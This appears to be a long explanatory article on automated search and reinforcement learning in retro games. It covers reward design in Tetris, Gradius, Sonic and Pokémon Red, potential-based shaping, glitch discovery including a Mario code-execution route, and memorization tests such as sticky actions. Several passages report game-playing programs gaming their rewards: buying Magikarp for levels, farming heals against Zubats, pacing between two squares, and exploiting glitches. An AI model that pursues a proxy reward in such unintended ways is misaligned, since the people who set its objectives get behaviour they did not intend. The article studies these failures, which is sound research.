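In this formula, the lines term was worth 30 × 1,599 = 47,970 points at 1,599 lines. The next line should have raised it to 48,000, but the program misread 1,600 lines as 1,000 and calculated 30 × 1,000 = 30,000. The objective therefore fell by 17,970 points. A perfect well is worth only 1,500, so no improvement to the board could make up for the loss. Every state beyond line 1,599 scored lower than the states before it, so the search went back to explore something else.

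The engineer added the counter's high byte in 2020 because the low byte alone would have failed at 100 lines. His mistake about the high byte's format went unnoticed for six years. The game's developers never expected anyone to clear more than 300 lines, so they didn't need to store the hundreds as decimal digits. Garbage characters on the screen at level 160 had strengthened his suspicion that the game had a glitch.

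After the engineer corrected the format, the search passed level 160, reached level 255 and rolled over to level 0. This is the campaign's clearest evidence that the reward changes what the search finds, because a small correction to the reward ended the stall.

Antithesis suggests finding game glitches by searching the recorded data for any line count that is lower than the previous one or more than four higher. The same check would have caught the misread counter.

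The search met many glitches on the way to the rollover:

- Pieces took on colors that were almost invisible against the background.
- The game froze or reset.
- One level needed 80 lines instead of ten.
- A few levels before the rollover, the colors of the whole screen went wrong.
- On one path at level 255, the game hung while the score jumped from 999,999 to "FBFBFB" and the line count to "FB".

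The search also received more I-pieces than expected by chance, and fewer of the awkward S- and Z-pieces. The game's random numbers depend on the buttons pressed, and the search kept the button sequences that led to good boards, so it influenced the order of the pieces without being programmed to. Antithesis thinks this may explain why some pieces moved sideways and back for no visible reason as they fell.

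### Gradius: a clock as the reward

Counting the passage of time as progress made Learnfun's objectives worse. In Gradius, however, the screen scrolls by itself, so time does measure progress. Antithesis's final reward was the time since the console was switched on, provided the ship had never died.

Detecting death was difficult because the lives counter falls only after the death animation has finished. Until then, an exploding ship counts as alive, and because it has also lasted the longest, the search ranks it among the best states to continue from. The engineers instead used the byte that shows whether the death animation is playing.

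A reward this simple doesn't specify how to play. The ship used most of its power-ups on speed, passed through walls, and got past one boss by hiding in a corner until the boss left.

### Sonic: when the way forward is back

For Super Mario Bros., Antithesis told its system to maximize Mario's horizontal position. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) used a similar reward for 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games for the Sega Genesis. The levels tested whether a program could apply what it had learned on some of them to others. According to OpenAI's *Gym Retro*, the company's Retro Contest focused on the same ability.

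A program earned up to 9,000 points for its distance to the right of the start, scaled so that every level was worth the same. It also received a bonus for finishing, which started at 1,000 and fell steadily to 0 over 4,500 timesteps, or five minutes. A program that finished in two minutes would get 9,000 + 600 = 9,600 points.

Sonic lost points for moving left, but some levels can't be finished without doing so. In the second act of Labyrinth Zone, he runs right, has to go back left for a long stretch, and then runs right again. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back to the point total Sonic had before turning left.

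For their learning programs, Nichol and colleagues changed the reward so that it paid only when Sonic went further right than before in the same attempt. Suppose that a route goes from 0 to 3,000 points, back to 2,000 and on to 4,000:

| Part of the route | Original reward | Reward for new distance only |
|---|---|---|
| Right to 3,000 | +3,000 | +3,000 |
| Left to 2,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Right to 4,000 | +2,000 | +1,000 |
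| Total | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The change removed the penalty for turning back. The researchers report a sizable improvement but give no figures. The new reward still provides no information about when to turn back or how far to go.

Discounting makes such detours harder to learn. Learning programs usually multiply a reward t decisions away by γ^t, where γ is slightly less than 1, so that later rewards count for less. One of the programs used γ = 0.99 and made 15 decisions per second. A detour of 20 to 30 seconds takes 300 to 450 decisions, so when the detour begins, a reward at the far end counts for only about 5% to 1% of its full value.

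The researchers tested two learning methods, Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning, and PPO, which gradually makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. They also wrote a simple script called JERK. It runs right and jumps at random, goes left for a while if its reward has stopped rising, and replays its best attempts more and more often. These are the average scores on the 11 test levels, and on one of them, the first act of Hydrocity Zone:

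| Player | All test levels | Hydrocity Zone, Act 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,438 | 7,146 |
| PPO, trained on other levels first | 3,128 | 1,250 |
| Rainbow, trained on other levels first | 2,969 | 865 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 886 |
| JERK | 1,904 | 2,613 |
| PPO | 1,489 | 623 |

JERK doesn't use the screen image, but it did better than every learning program in Hydrocity Zone, probably because it turns back when it gets stuck. All three of Rainbow's runs there scored 867.2, as did all three runs that had trained on other levels first. The identical scores suggest that Sonic got stuck at the same spot each time.

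The reward can't explain the whole gap between people and programs. The people had less time, only an hour on each test level compared with about 18.5 hours of game time for the programs, but people can recognize a button that opens a door without first pressing it by chance.

### Pokémon Red: four rewards and their side effects

In Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game, the player explores a large map, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to win battles. The player earns a badge for defeating each of eight gym leaders. The game has no score and no single direction of travel, so programmers have to build a reward from other signs of progress.

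GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* describes Peter Whidden's project, which began with a reward for seeing something new, measured by changes in the pixels. With this reward, the program got out of the first town, but it stood still in front of animated water, which kept changing the pixels, and ran away from battles. Whidden then added a reward for the total level of the Pokémon in the player's party.

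The program now fought battles, but this reward had side effects too. The program once put some Pokémon into storage at a Pokémon Center, where players heal their party, and the total level dropped sharply. Afterward it avoided the centers until Whidden changed the reward again. It also bought Magikarp, a famously useless Pokémon, more than 10,000 times during training because each purchase added five levels at once.

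Whidden later worked with other researchers on a version with four rewards. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to complete about the first fifth of the game, and used these terms:

- **Events:** 2 points for each important battle, conversation or step in the story.
- **Navigation:** 0.005 points for each new position on the map.
- **Healing:** 2.5 times the fraction of its full health that each Pokémon regains, added up over the party.
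- **Levels:** 0.5 × min(T, 22 + (T − 22)/4), where T is the total level of the party. Each level is worth 0.5 up to a total of 22, and 0.125 after that.

The lower reward rate above 22 makes buying Magikarp less attractive. Five extra levels earn a weak party 2.5 points, but only 0.625 for one that has already reached 22.

The researchers then removed or enlarged individual terms. Brock and Misty are the first two gym leaders, and Misty's gym is in Cerulean City. Except in the last row, the programs started with Squirtle, a water Pokémon:

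| Rewards | Milestones, out of 7 | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Map positions visited | Heals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, for comparison | 7.00 | 100% | 100% | 1,997 | 23 |
| All four | 4.19 | 99% | 85% | 4,275 | 13 |
| No levels | 4.60 | 95% | 79% | 4,560 | 12 |
| No healing | 3.94 | 99% | 91% | 5,637 | 1 |
| No navigation | 0 | 0% | 0% | 35 | 0 |
| Navigation multiplied by ten | 1.04 | 4% | 0% | 3,284 | 0 |
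| All four, starting with Bulbasaur | 2.89 | 95% | 0% | 2,283 | 399 |

Each result is an average over only five training runs, which often differed widely. The small advantage of removing the level reward could easily be due to chance, but the effects of the navigation reward are too large for chance to explain.

Without the navigation reward, the program hardly left the starting point. At the reward's normal size, 400 new positions were worth as much as one event. When the reward was ten times larger, only 40 were needed, and the program avoided battles and menus to save time for walking. It still visited fewer positions than the program with the normal reward, probably because it seldom beat Brock and so stayed in the first part of the map. It also had less time, because each event extended the run by 2,048 steps and it triggered fewer events.

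The healing reward gives 1.25 points when a single Pokémon recovers from half health to full health, so two such recoveries are worth more than an event. Programs that started with Bulbasaur found a way to heal almost indefinitely in long battles with wild Zubats in a cave, where both sides used moves that drain health from the other. These programs never reached Cerulean City, while Bulbasaur runs without the healing reward got there 26% of the time.

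The program received the same reward for every event, whether it was earning a badge or completing an optional errand. It beat Misty in only 27% of runs, since it could continue to the next city without her badge.

When Pleines and colleagues let the program choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Charmander was one step closer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, receiving 2 points one step later reduces their value by 0.006 points, while the 2 points for beating Brock, more than 3,000 steps away, were worth less than 0.00025 points when the program made its choice.

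In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) found a simpler problem in the opening minutes of the game. Their program received a small reward for every movement, so it walked back and forth between two squares. Their final reward gives 0.2 points per square moved, so without penalties, 100 such steps would earn 20 points, as much as reaching the tall grass where wild Pokémon live.

Mudireddy and Patibandla added penalties for repeated actions and positions, and the share of attempts with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. The penalties targeted much the same behavior that defined a loop, so the drop doesn't show that the program got better at the game. They don't compare how often the program completed its tasks with and without the penalties.

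*The Environment* describes a project to play the whole game. The project left some tasks out of the reward and used scripts to do them. The scripts supplied unlimited money, threw away surplus items, taught certain moves and solved the boulder puzzles. The project also periodically cleared the record of visited places so the program could earn exploration rewards for them again.

### How the kinds of reward compare

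| Reward | What a person supplies | How often it gives a signal | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from a demonstration | A short recording | On most frames | Counts waiting as progress, or misses the goal |
| Game score | The score's address and format | Often in Pac-Man, rarely in Montezuma's Revenge | Repeats easy points |
| Distance | The position's address and a direction | On almost every movement | Gets stuck where the route turns back |
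| Sub-goals | A list of events and a way to detect each one | Rarely, about 52 times per run in Pokémon Red | Skips difficult events, or does nothing useful between them |
| Exploration | A definition of what counts as new | Often at first, then less and less | Watches animations, or avoids fights to keep exploring |

Nobody appears to have compared all five rewards on the same game with the same search, so differences between the games and programs also affect this comparison. Combining rewards can help where one reward alone gives no guidance. In Pokémon Red, the navigation reward led the program from one event to the next. But each added reward needs a weight, and a wrong weight can ruin the result.

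### Potential-based shaping

An extra reward that guides a program toward a goal is called a shaping reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to add one without changing which behavior is best. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

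F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The program receives this in addition to the reward for the real goal. Over a run of T steps, nearly all the potentials cancel, and the discounted total of the extra rewards is

γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the programmer sets the potential of every final state to 0, the extra rewards total −Φ(first state), whatever the program does in between. They therefore can't make a worse plan score higher than a better one.

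In Pokémon Red, for example, the potential could be 2.5 times the fraction of health that a Pokémon has left. Ignoring the discount, dropping from full to half health would subtract 1.25 points and healing would add them back, so the agent would gain nothing from the endless battles with Zubats. The actual reward gave 1.25 points for healing but subtracted nothing for losing health, so each cycle of losing health and healing increased the total reward.

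Deriving rewards from a potential would also remove the gain from walking back and forth between two squares, because each step back would cancel the reward for the step forward. Magikarp would no longer be worth buying just for its levels, since the reward for them would cancel out by the end of the run. Charmander would also lose its advantage if the early event and level rewards came from a potential. But the program still couldn't easily learn that Squirtle is better, because beating Brock comes too long after the choice of starter.

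Potential-based shaping would help much less for Sonic. The original distance reward already cancels out, apart from the discount, when Sonic moves left and then right again, yet programs still got stuck. Shaping preserves the best plan, but a program may never find it if the first steps lose points. The same problem arose at the Pokémon Center, which the program avoided even though taking the stored Pokémon out again would have restored the lost levels.

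It also can't add a goal that the main reward lacks, such as reducing the opponent's health in The Karate Kid. It wouldn't have got Antithesis's search past level 160 either. If the misread formula had been the potential, the best possible play would still have continued beyond 1,600 lines, but a search that ranks states by that potential would have discarded the states beyond that point.

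## How do automated searches find glitches and sequence breaks?

A program can raise its reward in an unexpected way without finding a fault in the game. Playfun's careless stacking in Tetris and the Pokémon Red program's Magikarp purchases both raised the reward, but the games were working as their makers intended. The fault was in the reward, and a different reward would have removed the behavior.

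A glitch is a fault in the game that exists regardless of the reward a program uses. A sequence break is playing parts of the game out of their intended order. Glitches often make sequence breaks possible, as with the warp from World 1-2 to World 5. But many glitches don't let the player reach anywhere new, and players can sometimes skip ahead using only moves that work normally.

### Why searches run into glitches

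A search program tries input sequences without regard to how the game is meant to be played, and keeps the resulting states that score well. It can test running into a wall like any other input sequence, whereas most people soon learn how a game is supposed to work and play it that way.

Antithesis makes a similar point about its Zelda goals, which specified what Link should achieve but not how. The search therefore tried many ways of reaching each goal, including some that a person writing a test would not have considered. The fixed order of the dungeons narrowed the search, and Antithesis admits that it could have missed a bug that appears only when Link finishes the third dungeon before the second.

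Savestates help because they preserve partial successes. Suppose a glitch needs a specific input on each of three consecutive frames. With 256 possible inputs per frame, random play gets all three right about once in 256³ = 16,777,216 tries. If the program recognizes each correct input and saves the state that follows, each step takes 256 tries on average, for a total of 768.

This works only if the objective can tell the intermediate states apart. If the first correct input changes nothing that the objective measures, the resulting state looks the same as the states after the 255 wrong inputs. The search has no reason to keep it, so it has to find the first two inputs together:

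| Correct inputs that the search recognizes | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| All three | 256 + 256 + 256 = 768 |
| Only the second and third | 65,536 + 256 = 65,792 |
| Only the third | 16,777,216 |

In the last row, savestates give no advantage. The same problem held up the Metroid search at the red door, because the search treated states with and without missiles as equivalent.

Real searches choose some of the 256 inputs more often than others. TestFlows' *Testing Super Mario Using a Behavior Model Autonomously (Part 1)*, an article from a software-testing project, describes the method that Antithesis used for Super Mario Bros. On each frame, every button has about a 10% chance of switching between pressed and released. The chance that only one particular button changes is 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.8%. Three such changes in a row therefore take about 9,100 tries without savestates,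 far fewer than the 16.8 million needed when all inputs are equally likely. But a trick that needs all eight buttons to change on the same frame would take about 100 million tries.

A search can't find a glitch if its input method can't produce the required inputs. Go-Explore holds each action for four frames, so it can't perform a trick that needs a different input on each of three consecutive frames, however long it runs.

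### What the searches exploited

Playfun's best-documented glitch involves two Goombas. Murphy describes how Mario bounced off one and rose toward the feet of the other. He was moving too slowly to reach the platform above, and an enemy normally hurts him if he hits it from below. But he reached the top of his jump just before the second Goomba touched him. The game counts contact as a stomp whenever Mario is moving downward, even if the enemy is above him, so he got an extra bounce that carried him up to the platform.

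The program could use the bounce without encoding the rule for stomping, as long as it tried a future that included the bounce and the memory at the end ranked well under the learned orderings. It could then repeat the timing exactly.

In Zelda, Antithesis's search found two tricks that speedrunners already used: block clipping, in which Link moves into a solid block, and one they call khananakey. The search also got Link into the strip at the edge of the screen that displays his health and items, which is no use in a speedrun.

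The Metroid search broke the intended sequence in Kraid's lair by bomb jumping. When Samus is curled into a ball, the blast from one of her bombs lifts her, and a well-timed series of blasts can take her higher than a normal jump. This is probably better described as a sequence break without a glitch, because the bombs worked as usual, though Antithesis lists it among the bugs its system found. Samus also went through walls and left the map, and those were clearly glitches.

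In another run, the search entered a password that started the game with major power-ups. Passwords are a normal feature of Metroid that lets players resume an earlier game, so entering one was legal, but Antithesis considered it cheating and discarded the run.

TestFlows built its own search for a four-level Python remake of Super Mario Bros. It scored each path by

score = level × 10⁹ + x × 10³ + (999 − time)

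where x is Mario's horizontal position in pixels and the time is in seconds. A path that had reached pixel 2,836 of Level 1 after 23 seconds scored 1,002,836,976. The large multipliers make this a lexicographic ordering on level, distance and speed.

In Level 4, Mario touched a fire bar, a rotating chain of fireballs, and became invisible. He then passed the remaining obstacles and reached the end. TestFlows suspected that its setup might have caused this, because it was running the game at 300 frames per second, five times the normal rate. In Level 2, the same setting seemed to make Mario's temporary invincibility last longer. An NES emulator can run faster without this problem, because the game still does the same calculations for each frame.

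The table includes two cases from earlier searches, Go-Explore and JaffarPlus:

| Game | What the search favored | What it exploited | Kind of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. (playfun) | Increases in the learned orderings | Stomping an enemy from below | Glitch |
| Zelda | New screen regions, damage, items and sub-goals | Moving into solid blocks | Glitch |
| Metroid | New positions, and later more health and missiles | Passing through walls and getting past the red door | Glitch and sequence break |
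| Metroid | The same | Bomb jumping | Sequence break |
| Metroid | The same | Guessing a password | Legal play that skips part of the game |
| Montezuma's Revenge (Go-Explore) | New cells and a higher score | Staying in a room where gems kept appearing | Glitch |
| Pinball (JaffarPlus) | Reaching 100,000 points quickly | Getting all 100,000 points at once | Glitch |
| Mario remake (TestFlows) | Level, distance and speed | Becoming invisible after touching a fire bar | Glitch, possibly due to the frame rate |

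The rewards probably influenced which kinds of glitches the searches found. Searches rewarded for a high score found faults that produce points, while those rewarded for reaching new positions found ways through walls. A glitch that neither raised the score nor led to a new position might occur many times without the search keeping the resulting state.

These are individual cases, mostly from people describing their own programs. They show that searches can find glitches, but not how often they do or what share of a game's glitches they would find.

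### How anyone notices

A search records a higher score or a new position the same way whether or not a glitch produced it, so someone has to notice the glitch. Watching the play, as Murphy did, takes time. Antithesis's video of one complete Zelda run lasts three hours at normal speed, and it leaves out every branch the search abandoned.

A map can summarize many runs. Antithesis stored Samus's position as the search explored, then drew all the positions in one picture. One of these pictures included a room that doesn't exist in the game. A person needs to know the real map or have a copy to compare in order to spot the extra room. The method also works only for glitches that affect position. Playfun's stomp wouldn't look unusual on a map, because the platform Mario reached is an ordinary part of the level.

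Another approach is to write down rules and have a program check them. *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019) describes agents that generate test sequences for a game. A separate program replays the sequences and uses an automated oracle to check the game's behavior against its design constraints.

TestFlows added a similar check to its Mario search. *Testing Super Mario Using a Behavior Model Autonomously (Part 2)* describes a behavior model, a set of rules that the program tests on every frame. For example, Mario may fall only if nothing is supporting him, and he may not exceed a maximum speed. He may move right only if he already has speed in that direction or the player is pressing Right.

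At first, errors in the model caused many of the violations. When Mario collides with a brick or a shell, the game moves him out of it, and he may shift to the right even if the player presses nothing. The rules had left this out. The developers changed the game to report when a collision had moved him, so that the model could allow for it. They also added rules that Mario must not overlap a solid object or move too far in one frame.

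The improved model helped them find several real bugs. The most striking one made Mario suddenly jump across the screen in Level 4:

1. Two of the invisible boxes that the game uses to detect collisions overlapped by one pixel.
2. When Mario touched the base of a fire bar, the game moved him sideways out of one box, but he still overlapped the other.
3. The game treated the remaining overlap as a bump on the head and pushed him down into the floor.
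4. On the next frame, it moved him sideways out of the floor, all the way to its far edge.

When the model detected the problem, Mario had just moved 6 pixels horizontally and 40 vertically, both within the model's limits. Only the rule about overlapping solid objects was broken, so a model without that rule would have missed the fault on that frame. The game is deterministic, so the developers could replay the path until they understood the cause, then remove the extra box.

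Checking for glitches automatically is easier when the developers can change the game's code. On the NES, the checking program would have to work out from memory where the solid objects are, using something like the commented disassembly of Super Mario Bros. Someone also has to decide what the game's makers intended. A rule that Mario must be above an enemy to stomp it would flag playfun's glitch, but that rule comes from a person's idea of what stomping means, not from the game's code.

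### A glitch that people found

A crash is easier to notice. According to GamesRadar+, a casual player called Luigi's Sidekick posted a clip on 13 March 2025 of The Lost Levels crashing in World 8-4. Speedrunners later saw the clip, realized that the crash might permit arbitrary code execution, and found a way to use it to end the game. *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025), submitted on 1 April, uses this method.

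The game has a small number of memory slots for enemies, and Bowser or a long fire bar takes up two. If one of them appears when only one slot is free, the game looks past the end of the list for a second slot and writes into the first byte it finds that holds 0. The first time this happens, the byte is unused. The second time, the byte can be the type number of a green Koopa, which is 0. The new number doesn't correspond to a real enemy, so the game jumps to an address in RAM near the bytes that hold the controller inputs.

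Super Mario Bros. contains the same mistake, but alexyweb and colleagues thought that none of its levels would allow an invalid enemy to appear. A year later, players found a route that corrupts a different byte. In their notes, HappyLee and four other players describe how it works on the version for the Famicom Disk System, Nintendo's Japanese disk drive:

1. **Finish the Minus World.** The levels on this version have an end, and finishing them unlocks a second quest in which Buzzy Beetles replace Goombas.
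2. **Return as Luigi and swim past the flagpole.** The game is reading program code as a list of enemies here, and several of them are Bowsers.
3. **Fill the enemy slots.** A Buzzy Beetle turns toward the player when it lands. If Luigi is on the right side of the screen, it walks right and takes up the slot that the trick needs filled.
4. **Trigger the mistake twice.** The first Bowser fills two unused bytes. The second writes 0x84 to the byte that records whether the player is standing, jumping or climbing.
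5. **Send the processor to the graphics chip.** The game looks beyond the end of its list of movement routines and jumps to addresses that belong to the chip. There, the processor reads the height of a Blooper, a squid-like enemy, as an instruction.
6. **Change the game's code.** If the height is 0x9C, the instruction writes 8 to address 0x9C9D, in the code that controls power-ups.
7. **Reset the console and start World 3-1.** The changed code is still there. Once a mushroom has finished rising from its block, the processor jumps into RAM and runs on to the controller inputs, provided that the enemies, the screen and Mario are in suitable positions.
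8. **Enter the final inputs.** Twelve frames of inputs act as 12 instructions. They change the world number to 8 and start the ending.

Step 6 is possible because the disk version copies the game's program into writable memory. An earlier run on TASVideos executed a player's code in the cartridge version, but it had to prepare the memory with another game and then swap cartridges.

HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* reports a time of 5 minutes and 15 seconds for the new run, which is slower than finishing the game normally. The trick also depends on how the processor and graphics chip happen to line up when the console powers on. The players got it to work at least three times on a real console, but not every time.

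### Which steps could a search have found?

A search that favored progress through the game would have had a reason to take only a few of these steps. Other measures could guide it through more of them:

| Step | What a search could measure | Does it count as ordinary progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the Minus World | World number and whether the second quest is available | Yes |
| Play as Luigi | Which character is playing | No |
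| Swim past the flagpole | Horizontal position | Yes |
| Fill the enemy slots | Number of slots in use | No |
| Trigger the mistake | Changes to bytes beyond the enemy list | No |
| Jump to the graphics chip | Address of the next instruction | No |
| Change the power-up code | Changes to the game's program | No |
| Run the controller inputs | Address of the next instruction | No |
| Start the ending | The byte that starts the ending | Yes |

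Some of the extra measures aren't specific to Mario. Antithesis suggests searching for inputs that make a program write past the end of a buffer, a block of memory set aside for data. The enemy list is a buffer, so a search for such writes might have found the first overflow without anyone knowing that code execution was possible. The search would still have needed to reach the right part of the Minus World during the second quest.

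Part of the discovery came from an automated search. OnehundredthCoin, one of the five players, saved the state just before the processor read an instruction from the graphics chip. He tried all 256 possible values for the byte it would read, restoring the state each time. About 20 of the values changed memory in ways that might be useful, and threecreepio checked these against the disassembly.

One early candidate was 0x8F, which damaged the code that scrolls the screen. This sent the processor into RAM, and threecreepio got it to within 20 bytes of where the game stores controller inputs, but there was no way to get it through the remaining bytes. A search that scored states by their distance to the controller inputs would have ranked this one very highly and might have spent a long time on it.

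The value that worked, 0x9C, looked much less promising at first. With Mario, it changes the byte at 0x9C9C, but Simplistic6502, another player, noticed that playing as Luigi would shift the change to the next byte, 0x9C9D. Even then, the effect appears only after a reset, in another level, when a mushroom has finished rising. A search that measured distance to the controller inputs would find no improvement before that point. Threecreepio recognized the possibility by reading the code, and could control the exploit about 15 minutes after first testing it.

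## Does a winning input sequence show that a program can play the game?

An input sequence that finishes a game proves that a route through the game exists, but not that the program that found it can play, because the sequence works only if everything happens exactly as it did before. A program could therefore get a high score by memorizing one good sequence, without being able to respond to what is on the screen.

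This objection applies more to playfun's output than to playfun itself, which makes a new decision every ten frames and could start from any savestate. But playfun tests its futures in an emulator that always responds the same way to the same inputs, so random changes to the game would make its predictions unreliable too.

### The Brute

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Marlos Machado and colleagues measured how well a program can play by memorization alone. They used a program called the Brute, which identifies each situation by every action and observation since the game began. In a deterministic game, the actions determine the observations, so the screen provides no additional information.

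The Brute stores these histories in a tree, with a branch for each action it has tried and the points that followed. It works backward from the ends of the branches to find the best total. It usually follows the best sequence so far, but occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It needs to try each action only once from each position in the tree, because the same action there always gives the same result.

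Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning programs on five Atari games. DQN, the standard deep Q-learning program, learned from the screen, while Sarsa used hand-designed features of the screen. After 50 million frames of practice, the Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders and the lowest in the other three games. In an earlier evaluation with different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

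### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the emulator, without changing the game's rules, to tell memorization from skill. On every frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the action it executed on the previous frame instead of the program's new one.

Suppose that a stored sequence makes Mario run right and press A on the last frame before a pit. One time in four, the emulator repeats the previous input, and Mario runs off the edge. Repeats matter only when the sequence changes buttons, because repeating a button that the player is still holding has no effect. The chance that n changes all happen on time is 0.75^n:

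| Button changes | Chance that all are on time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.32%, or 1 in 315 |
| 50 | 1 in 1.8 million |

If a sequence changes buttons every ten frames, 20 changes take a little over three seconds. Some late presses do no harm, but any of them can leave the character a few pixels out of position, and a stored sequence cannot correct the error.

A policy can correct it by looking at the screen. The chance that a change of input takes effect exactly k frames late is 0.25^k × 0.75. (The paper's formula swaps the two probabilities, which would make only a quarter of changes happen on time.) If Mario can clear the pit by jumping on any of four consecutive frames, a policy that presses A on the first will miss all four only if the emulator repeats the old input four times in a row, which has a probability of 0.25^4, or about 0.4%.

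When Machado and colleagues repeated their experiment with sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while the learning programs lost at most about 19%:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, normal | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
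| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute also practiced with sticky actions, so its low scores don't come simply from replaying a sequence learned without them. The same actions led to many different histories, and the Brute treated each one as a new situation, even if the screen looked almost the same. It could hardly use what it learned from one history in another.

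An older test makes the program wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, before it starts playing. A single stored sequence then fails in most games, but the game is still deterministic after the wait. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this test, and that the wait has no effect in Freeway.

Sticky actions make precise glitches unreliable as well. A glitch that needs a new input on each of three consecutive frames would work only 0.75³, or 42%, of the time. A program may therefore score low with sticky actions even if it has found a real exploit that it can repeat perfectly in the normal game.

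### Turning a sequence into a policy

One reply to the objection is that a winning sequence can help to train a program that does respond to the screen. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained a network by starting its practice near the end of a recorded game and gradually moving the start earlier:

1. Load a savestate from near the end of the demonstration.
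2. Let the network play from there, and train it to increase the game score.
3. When at least 20% of its attempts score as much as the demonstration did from the same point, move the starting point a little earlier.
4. Repeat until the network is starting from the beginning of the game.

To learn to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the network might start right in front of the key, where it needs only one jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder that leads to the key, and then on the far side of the enemy in the way. Each time the starting point moves back, the network has already learned most of the route ahead.

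The backward method saves steps in a similar way to savestates in a search. When a reward requires N correct actions in a row, each chosen from two options, Salimans and Chen expect random play to need on the order of 2^N steps and the backward method on the order of N². For 20 actions, that is roughly a million steps compared with 400.

"Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration" describes a network trained from a recorded game that scored 71,500 points. The researchers made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game to undo mistakes. The trained network scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than the researchers had and used a key that they hadn't known would reappear after a while, so it was doing more than copying the recording.

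But it still depended heavily on its chosen actions being carried out. With sticky actions, its average score fell to about 10,000, and with a 1% chance of a random action at each decision, it fell to 8,400. With a random wait at the start, most attempts still matched the demonstration's score. Training had taken two weeks on 128 graphics processors, which was too much computing for Salimans and Chen to repeat to see how much the results varied. They also couldn't find settings that worked for the full games of Pitfall! and Gravitar.

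Go-Explore's second phase uses a modified version of the backward method and adds random variation during training. The demonstrations come from its exploration phase, so nobody has to record them. When Ecoffet and colleagues trained on one sequence that finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, only 40% of their attempts succeeded. They then gave each network ten sequences from different searches, and all five attempts succeeded. These policies averaged 43,763 points with both sticky actions and random waits, and finished the first level 99.8% of the time.

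Ecoffet and colleagues chose to remove the sequences that exploited the bug in the gem room before training the policies, so the policies' score doesn't depend on demonstrations of that bug. If they had kept those sequences, the second phase might have produced a policy that could exploit the bug reliably.

In their later paper, Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies for 11 games. Here are five of them, with exploration scores from the deterministic games and policy scores with sticky actions:

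| Game | Exploration phase | Trained policy | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 6,945 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,187 |

The policies sometimes beat the sequences they learned from because the second phase is better at making small improvements and can combine the best parts of ten demonstrations. In Gravitar and Venture, however, the policies lost some of what the search had found. The second phase also takes far longer than the search. For most games, it ran for 10 billion frames, or more than five years of play, compared with 2 billion for the search.

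With hand-made cells instead of downscaled images, the policies for Montezuma's Revenge averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of 1.2 million. The game's time limit of 400,000 frames was then the main constraint on the score.

Some researchers questioned whether it was fair to train with savestates and a deterministic game when other programs had to cope with randomness throughout. Ecoffet and colleagues answered that it depends on the problem. They saw no reason to avoid savestates when a good simulator is available and only the final policy has to handle surprises, but a program that has to learn in the real world can't reload an earlier state.

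A later version of Go-Explore never loads a savestate. It trains one network to travel from cell to cell along a stored route, then explores from the end. With the same kind of game-specific cells, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall!. Those scores are far below the 1,731,645 and 102,571 of the version with savestates, but above the average person's. Go-Explore's success therefore doesn't depend entirely on savestates.

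Training a policy doesn't rule out memorization either. Pleines and colleagues say they did not address generalization in Pokémon Red, because their programs always started from the same state and influenced the game's random numbers only through their own actions. They suggest using modified copies of the game with different starting conditions, such as which Pokémon the player can choose.

### When the sequence is the product

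The objection about memorization doesn't apply to speedrunning or software testing, because neither use requires the program to respond to surprises. A tool-assisted speedrun is a fixed input sequence, and a tester who finds a bug wants a sequence that triggers it every time.

An exploit may, however, depend on an error in the emulator rather than on the game itself. A search that tries billions of inputs may find such an error. TASVideos gives this possibility as the main reason for console verification, which means running the sequence on the original console with a replay device.

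Devices usually wait for the console to read the controller before moving to the next input, according to TASVideos' instructions. On some consoles they have to follow the video signal or count clock cycles instead. If a device sent one input every sixtieth of a second, the game might not read the controller during a frame that took the console too long, and every later input would arrive early.

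Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* explains that an input sequence made in an emulator works on an unmodified console only if the emulator reproduces every component closely enough, including any extra chips in the cartridge.

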